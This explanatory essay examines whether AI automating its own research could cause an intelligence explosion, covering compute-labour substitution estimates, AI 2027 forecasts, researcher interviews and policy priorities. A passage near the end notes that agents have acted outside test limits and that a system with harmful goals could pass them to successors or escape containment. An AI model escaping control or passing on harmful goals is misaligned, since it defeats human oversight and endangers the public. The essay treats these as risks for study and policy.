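Labor and compute could be substitutes or complements in AI research. A careful researcher might learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten, in which case labor would substitute for compute. But if every idea eventually needs a large test, the two are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute only lengthens the wait to run experiments.

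Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the relationship with a standard economic formula:

research effort = [γ × C^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is compute for research, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company will use σ percent more compute per researcher. Labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1 and the weights are equal, effort is the square root of labor times the square root of compute, as in Cotra's calculation.

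At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/L). If C and L both start at 1, effort is 1. Ten times the labor raises effort to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. However much labor is added, the first term stays at 0.5, so effort can never exceed 2. The table shows effort for other values of σ, with compute fixed and no crowding.

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
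|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

The condition for an explosion also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r above 1 is still enough. If σ is exactly 1 and labor and computing power have equal weights, r has to exceed 2, because labor counts for only half. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the loop eventually fades. It could continue if ideas instead got easier to find as software improved, but Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion. A high ceiling would still allow a large burst of progress before the loop faded.

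### What four laboratories bought

Researchers at Epoch AI had no measurement from AI, so they borrowed an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. That estimate implies that progress on fixed compute could never be much more than six times as fast as today. Whitfill and Wu tried to get a figure for AI research itself, collecting 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

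Whitfill and Wu use the fall in chip prices relative to researchers' wages to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Each time wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 2.58 would use six times as much compute per researcher, and compute would take up a larger share of its budget. With σ = 0.5, it would use only 41 percent more, and compute's share would fall. Their estimate for the four laboratories was 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

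They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, keeping everything else the same, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

The same spending leads to opposite conclusions because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A given amount of calculation got cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size got more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest run grows a thousandfold, an experiment at 1 percent of its size costs a hundred times as much. The companies also shifted their budgets toward compute. If they did so as compute got cheaper,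 they were substituting it for something else, but if they did so because it got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole decade, so they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

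Whitfill and Wu also reran the analysis in several ways and describe the results as similar. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it, but the first fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. That puts it below the threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap progress at about 325 times today's pace.

The first version is based on better data. However, if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, and it changed completely. The study therefore can't settle whether compute is a bottleneck, but it does show that the answer depends on whether the analysis includes the size of the training runs.

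### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

Software progress relieves the bottleneck if small experiments are informative enough. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note published a few months before the study. On his view, a software loop increases both inputs at once, so the original objection no longer applies.

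Computing power holds research back if experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest run, because better software then doesn't increase the number of experiments. A company with research compute equal to a third of its largest run has enough for about 33 experiments at 1 percent of that run's size, however efficient its software is. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, it has enough for about 333.

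Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a tight limit on the whole field, but weaker evidence about the leading companies, because a company whose research budget grows a hundredfold along with its training runs can still run its 33 experiments.

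The transformer is some evidence that small experiments can identify ideas that matter in large models, because its growing advantage over the LSTM was already visible in Gundlach and colleagues' small models. But researchers who relied on small experiments would still miss ideas that help only in large models, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

### Why Davidson expects a high ceiling

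Davidson's other arguments are mostly reasons not to apply estimates from the rest of the economy to AI research. Those estimates imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust the estimated ceilings, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

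The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, probably because businesses need years to reorganize around a cheaper input. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They might, but if compute is the bottleneck, they would need to find a way to learn more from fewer or smaller experiments.

Economists also measure the effect of adding workers to a business, not of making its workers smarter. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, and the median guess was six times. The survey was small and hypothetical, but it suggests that better judgment helps more than a larger headcount.

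Davidson's main argument is that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. A ceiling of six would mean that trillions of superhuman researchers, starting work today, could make software improve only six times as fast. Davidson thinks they could do better because they could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, choose better ideas and speed up every piece of code. Factories have few comparable options. AI could also improve through better data or better tools around the model, and the bottleneck would have to block all of these routes to hold progress back. Davidson concedes that a skeptic can still accept a low ceiling, and no experiment has ruled one out.

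Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would not limit research much until late in an explosion. The table above suggests that this somewhat understates the limit, since with a thousand times as much labor, research goes 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at 0.83. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

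### Whether Anthropic's extra speed came from extra chips

Faster growth in the compute used for experiments could help explain Anthropic's doubled pace. The doubling had looked like evidence for Davidson's side because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute, because a company gains more from testing ideas and code once AI makes them easy to produce.

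The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes labor four times as productive and Anthropic responds with four times the research compute, progress is four times as fast, because 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4. Without the extra compute, it would be about 2.1 times as fast. Measured in doublings, labor accounts for 55 percent of the fourfold gain. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80 percent in the same proportion gives 44 percent for AI's labor and 36 percent for compute.

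Tadepalli bases the split on what a sensible company would have done rather than on data about what Anthropic did. If extra chips get more expensive as the company uses more of them, it would buy fewer and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, Tadepalli's figure is that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The summary also quotes a researcher METR interviewed, who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

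METR forecast that neither experiment compute nor strongly diminishing returns would be a significant bottleneck over the next year, according to Mowshowitz and Barlark. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence, which included its analysis of the bottlenecks, could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Even if METR is right, the forecast is poor evidence about a self-improvement loop on fixed hardware, because Anthropic can keep buying or reassigning chips when experiments run short of compute.

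### Work that stays with people

A bottleneck can also come from tasks AI cannot do. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work 20 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 4.5, but the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 14.5 days and goes about 6.9 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

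Even if AI finished its 90 percent instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could not exceed 10.

The speed-up also depends on how AI improves. In the example, doubling AI's speed from 20 to 40 times raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 8.2. Halving the human share from 10 percent to 5 instead raises it to 10.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which more efficient AI does more research work on the same chips, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so more AI work can't fully make up for the human tasks. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which would be a further limit.

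The human share has been falling, and the acceleration can continue only if it keeps falling. According to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The simple formula also understates the possible speed-up by assuming that people and AI work in turn. People can judge one experiment while agents set up the next, and a laboratory can shift toward projects that need less human time. But if people have to approve every important decision, either because AI judges badly or because the company wants to keep control, the human share stops falling and the speed-up levels off.

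### Training runs that last months

Suppose a company does four months of research and then trains its next model for two. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from six months to 2.4, a 2.5-fold speedup. Even if the research were instant, training would still take two months, so the cycle could never be more than three times as fast.

Buying more chips doesn't easily remove this delay. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Trammell calls this serial depth. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments at once, but it needs a technological advance, such as faster chips, to finish any one of them sooner. If an idea needs six rounds of two-week experiments, each based on the results of the last, it takes 12 weeks whether ten agents or ten thousand work on it.

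A company could cut a training run from two months to one, but that would halve the run's compute, and software efficiency would have to double to make up for it. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, a doubling takes 3.6 months, so the company would save one month but lose the equivalent of 3.6 months of software progress. If software improved ten times as fast, a doubling would take only 11 days, and the shorter run would be worthwhile. Long training runs are partly a response to slow software progress, so they should get shorter if that progress speeds up.

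Some improvements don't require a new pre-training run. Faster code and better tools can help existing agents as soon as they are ready, and developers can post-train the same model again. Waiting time therefore firmly limits some of the largest gains, but not every round of self-improvement. It would be most serious if major advances in ability still required long pre-training runs.

### Too many agents on the same problem

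Trammell's other limit is the difficulty of dividing research among a growing number of agents without duplicating work. For example, if 100 agents each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will cover about 63 of them on average, because many agents will choose the same idea. A thousand agents would cover practically all 100, so ten times as many agents would test only about 1.6 times as many ideas.

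A coordinator could avoid most of this by assigning each idea to one agent, and AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new agents can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, are an early example of the technology needed. Full automation could therefore greatly increase, one time, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once.

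The agents' similarity is also a weakness, because copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the example, if all 100 agents were drawn to the same 20 ideas, they would cover only those, and adding more agents would not help. Developers may be able to train agents to think less alike, but today AI teams are much less varied than human ones.

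Even with enough chips, AI agents would still have to choose which experiments to run. A model with 10 trillion weights, each with only two possible values, could take 2^(10 trillion) forms, far too many to try. Agents also have to learn from the results before choosing the next experiments, which limits how much they can do at once.

### Experiments that could measure the limits

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ directly instead of inferring it from what companies bought.

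One way to do this is to give several groups of AI agents the same problem, randomly limit some groups to a tenth of the usual compute, and compare how far they get. Under the formula with equal weights, the rationed groups would work at 18 percent of the normal pace if σ is 0.5, 32 percent if it is 1, and 46 percent if it is 2.58. Rationing compute is much cheaper than giving a group ten times as many chips, and random assignment would rule out many other explanations that affect the laboratories' spending data.

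Cutting compute to a tenth would not distinguish between the values of σ that Davidson considers most likely. The predicted pace of research is 28 percent of normal at σ = 0.83 and 32 percent at σ = 1, and noise could easily hide that difference. With a thousandth of the compute, the predictions are 1 percent and 3.2 percent, but so little progress might be hard to measure.

Trammell's proposed test with increasingly large teams of agents could use a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun. Fixing the test's length would help separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas becoming harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they increase the number of agents that can usefully work together.

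To find out whether research needs experiments close to the frontier, a company could look back at changes it tested in its largest models and check how well small experiments had predicted the results. Trials on small models alone can't show this, and only a few companies have the records to make the comparison. If the predictions held up across several generations of models, the more pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis would lose much of its support.

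Better spending data would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Regular reports could replace the assumption that research always gets a third as much compute as training. They would need to cover several years and companies, because the estimate depends on how spending changed as chips got cheaper and training runs grew.

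## AI 2027 and the forecasters: who expects acceleration, and what it would bring

Nobody has yet run most of these experiments, so anyone who predicts when an intelligence explosion will happen has to guess their results. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known guess, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later postponed its dates by years, then returned to 2027 in November 2026.

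### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The scenario has four milestones:

- A superhuman coder (March 2027) does any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best coder, and 30 times as fast. With 5 percent of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher (August 2027) does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
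- A superintelligent AI researcher (November 2027) is vastly better at AI research than any person.
- Artificial superintelligence (December 2027) is vastly better than the best person at every kind of mental work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give each milestone a multiplier, the number of weeks of human-only software research that a company completes in one week with AI. For the superhuman coder, the multiplier is only 5. They estimate that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but people still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. The multiplier applies only to software, which accounts for about half of ordinary progress in the scenario. Growing compute accounts for the other half, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI improve about 5 times as fast overall.

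To get the dates, they estimated how long people would need for each step without AI and on fixed hardware, then shortened that time by the multiplier. If the multiplier rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work gets done, the step takes:

human-only time × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier | Time with AI, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | about 3.5 years | 5 to 25 | 4.2 months |
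| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The forecast fits more than a century of human research into about ten months, close to the nine months in the scenario. Each step would take people about five times as long as the one before, so the forecast allows for ideas getting harder to find. Progress still accelerates because the multiplier rises five- to tenfold per step. The returns to research, r, also compare the research workforce with the difficulty of finding ideas, but in this forecast both are largely guesses.

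Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Their 80 percent interval for the second step runs from 2.3 to 380 years of human work, and at the upper end the step would take almost six years even with AI. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their interval for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The scenario also allows for limited compute. In the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 15 million people. But software progress speeds up only about 50-fold, because the company is short of chips for experiments. Someone who thinks progress can speed up at most sixfold with fixed compute would still reject the scenario's later multipliers.

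### Where the 2027 date came from

The whole chain depends on when the superhuman coder arrives. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* bases its estimate mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The scenario starts with AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time on 30-minute tasks, and assumes that a superhuman coder could manage tasks that take a little over a year.

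Getting from 30 minutes to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 12 doublings. At a steady four months each, the recent pace when the scenario came out, they would take four years and end in 2029. The scenario instead assumes that each doubling is about 15 percent easier than the last. If each one also takes 15 percent less time, the 12 doublings take about 23 months and end in early 2027, about two years sooner than at the steady pace. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 27 months, so this curve has the kind of vertical asymptote that Ord objects to.

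There are arguments for expecting the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, to double faster and faster. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may require less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and AI was already starting to help with the research. But in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on the time horizon has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, and nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does.

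The scenario treated 2027 as the single most likely year for all this to happen, but the forecasters' medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, because a long delay seemed more plausible than a very early arrival. Co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

### How the scenario compared with events

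*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) concluded that progress on quantifiable measures had averaged about 65 percent of the predicted pace, though results varied widely. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent in July.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
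| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-center construction. The AI research speed-up, which drives all the scenario's events in 2027, had reached only 17 percent of its predicted level. The scenario's team replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI research is accelerating, so the critic had the better argument at the time.

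METR's assessment of Anthropic changed that. If AI supplied 80 percent of a doubling in pace, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Comparing it with the multipliers in the scenario's text gives a shorter lead of roughly three months. If software supplies half of ordinary progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 times requires a software multiplier of 2.4, which OpenBrain reaches at about the start of 2027. Either lead is a big change from 17 percent.

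### Later forecasts, then much earlier ones

Lifland moved his forecasts somewhat later within weeks of the scenario's publication. The AI Futures Project made a larger change in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A major reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before full automation. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was still late 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

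AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the forecasts, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The August update shortened them slightly more and added two kinds of evidence, revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

The November update changed the forecasts much more. Kokotajlo, who expected automation soonest, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters think one will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The definition of the researcher milestone has changed since the scenario, and is now roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers with no people over the world's best human researchers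 with no AI.

METR's report was the largest single influence, and the group checked it against several extrapolations:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its judgment about what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures on automation gives late 2027. Chan and colleagues cite the company's report that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, compared with 1 percent in March. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 percent in about November 2027.
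- Extending the speed-up that staff report for themselves gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. METR's estimates are also rough. Its range for the overall acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share stays at 80 percent, measured in doublings, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end, which would imply very different dates. The straight line through Anthropic's figures also assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first.

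The February 2027 date is the least convincing. Before METR's report, even the fastest version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that reach that speed-up selects those in which AI improves unusually quickly, and it continues to do so in those runs. But when something this unlikely happens, the model may be wrong. If Anthropic's progress jumped because of a new training method, for example, the remaining runs would wrongly predict that rapid progress would continue. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

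The group was right to shorten its forecasts, because the speed-up it had noted was missing in February had apparently arrived. The evidence for 2027 in particular is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues still want the industry to pause or slow frontier development now, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

### The case for lossy self-improvement

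Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become central to its own development without an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that recursive self-improvement requires three things: a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, larger gains with each round, and no loss of efficiency as the process continues. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress looks more linear than exponential.

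One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, and a model that gets better at some tasks doesn't necessarily get better at designing its successor. Lambert attributes more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training to the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that quickly achieves most of the official version's score therefore still has most of the difficult work left to do.

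Lambert also adopts Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Patents per thousand people, for example, peaked between 1850 and 1900. On this view, adding agents and compute leads to more and more repetition.

The best reply is that a loop can lose many improvements and still accelerate, as long as enough survive to help the next round. Rising difficulty doesn't rule out acceleration either, since chip research kept getting harder while its returns stayed far above the threshold. Lambert also wrote in March, before METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, whereas linear progress would have kept the pace constant.

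METR's measure covers well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects agents to do well. The doubling is evidence against linear progress on those tasks, but not against his claim that such gains are a poor guide to the ability to build a better model.

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics, coding and parts of AI research, systems can avoid this problem by training on tasks that a computer can check. Progress in biology may depend more on laboratory work, which is often slow and expensive.

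### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how automation might happen, what might stop it and what governments should do.

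Almost all of the 25 interviewees thought recursive self-improvement was possible, though Field and colleagues mention one dissenter in one place and two in another. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Many interviewees therefore thought it possible without expecting it. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, which could be much slower than a pace that fits years of progress into months.

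Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they may be especially bad at recognizing the rare valuable ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. The six-day research experiment in 2026 later showed much the same pattern.

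Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched confident objections repeatedly turn out to be wrong, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Some academics feared being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they raised it. Skeptics pointed out that companies benefit from exaggerating their progress to investors, and company staff acknowledged that strong believers are more likely to leave universities for AI companies. Direct experience and self-selection would both make company researchers more confident, and interviews can't show how much each contributes.

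The sample was small and not random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Ten came through personal recommendations and contacts, including some from a training program for AI safety researchers, which may have raised the share who were worried. One person devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts for several of the main comparisons. The interviews are also more than a year old, so some of the academics may have changed their minds.

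### Why the same evidence can support both sides

A workshop in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The organizer was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

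- AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but the work yields too little to sustain the acceleration, and progress levels off.
- AI automates some tasks, and the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they stay central even if it is fast.

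All four can look alike for years. If AI takes over another large share of research tasks, someone who expects an explosion will see faster progress toward automating the rest. Someone who expects a plateau will reply that these were the easy tasks, simple to describe and check, and that AI is only approaching the next obstacle sooner. People also interpret failures differently. When models in 2025 had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, skeptics saw a lack of general intelligence, while optimists blamed poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an explosion in advance.

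METR's result is open to the same two readings: a doubled pace could be the beginning of an explosion, or it could come just before the tasks that AI can't do start to limit progress. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later as evidence came in, which neither camp at the workshop seemed likely to do. But it changed its view of when an explosion would happen much more than its view of whether one would happen.

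Some evidence could help show which of these pictures is right. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over their old tasks, that supports the fourth. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's progress through four stages: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and directing research. If each stage takes less time than the last, a plateau becomes less likely. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two stages, where the disagreement is greatest.

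### What an explosion would bring

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

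The main benefit would be getting useful discoveries years or decades earlier. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing of materials. For someone with a disease that has no treatment, a ten-year delay in finding a cure could matter more than anything else about AI.

The same speed would leave less time to adapt. Cyberattacks and digital defenses might both move as fast as the AI behind them, but many other threats spread faster than the response to them. Even if AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, the virus would copy itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The order of discoveries matters too, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might arrive before adequate safeguards.

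Human oversight would also weaken. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what one AI system does in a day, so OpenBrain uses an older AI to help supervise the newer one. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to make this kind of supervision reliable. A system with harmful goals could pass them on to its successors or escape the computers meant to contain it. Agents have already acted outside the limits of their tests, but human extinction, the worst outcome Chan and colleagues consider, would require far more capable systems.

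An intelligence explosion could weaken the checks that keep any one group from taking control. Courts, elections, competitors and rival states limit power only as long as nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A country with a small lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and fear of this could lead a rival to attack first. If AI ran important parts of the state, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. Secrecy would make these risks worse. Of the 20 people in the interview study who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release.

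Chan and colleagues call these effects uncertain. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give people more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments, specialized materials and regulators. It might also speed up safety research. Competitors could copy the new abilities quickly enough to preserve the balance of power, and some advances might help defenders more than attackers.

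Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether AI that could automate its own development would also be good at most other things. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or long periods of trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, an intelligence explosion inside a company might have little visible effect at first, and governments would have some time to respond if they knew what was happening.

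### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues' first priority is therefore for AI companies to report standard measures to governments and outside auditors, such as how much research AI does, how fast software improves, and how companies divide spending among people, experiments and AI workers. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI use inside companies or don't specify what to report. Governments could also place independent inspectors inside AI companies, as they already do with nuclear plants and large banks. Almost all the researchers in the interview study favored some form of transparency, though they were divided over "red lines" that would trigger a drastic response. One pointed out that defining such a line more precisely makes it match the danger less closely.

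The second priority is to be able to steer or slow an explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, limit how fast capabilities may rise, and prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers. Testing the most capable systems on isolated networks would make escape harder. Governments could also pay for research that companies have too little incentive to do, such as safety work and treatments for neglected diseases. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents and develop ways to verify agreements before they need them.

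The third is to prepare for the effects, with emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control, better defenses against biological attacks, and rules that keep a government's own AI systems within the law. Chan and colleagues also want citizens to have access to capable AI so they can detect and challenge abuses. Many of these safeguards take years to set up, so governments would have to start before they know whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

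Powers to slow AI research carry their own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly written rules to hold back every company except one it favors, creating the concentration of power that the rules were supposed to prevent. Slower research would also delay cures. Chan and colleagues leave open where to set the thresholds, and they argue more for developing these tools than for using any of them now.

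## If the loop fades: how AI progress and its risks would continue

If the returns to research, r, are below 1, AI will still improve a great deal, and very quickly at first. Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. The table shows the loop at r = 0.7, where it fades, and at r = 1.2, where it accelerates.

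| Doublings | Software efficiency | Latest doubling at r = 0.7 | Total time at r = 0.7 | Latest doubling at r = 1.2 | Total time at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 4 | 16-fold | 2.4 months | 6.6 months | 0.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 7 | 128-fold | 5.9 months | 20 months | 0.5 months | 5.1 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 14.5 months | 53 months | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |

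Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency doubles every six months before full automation. The seventh doubling in the fading loop takes about that long, so the loop is faster than the old pace for only the first 20 months. By then the software is 128 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken three and a half years at the old pace. Later doublings take longer, so the lead shrinks. All ten take about four and a half years, only half a year less than at the old pace. But the old pace relied on adding researchers and chips every year, and the loop continues without more of either.

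The fading loop also continues to raise efficiency, which in the long run rises about fivefold each time the elapsed time doubles, until the software nears the limit of what the chips can do.

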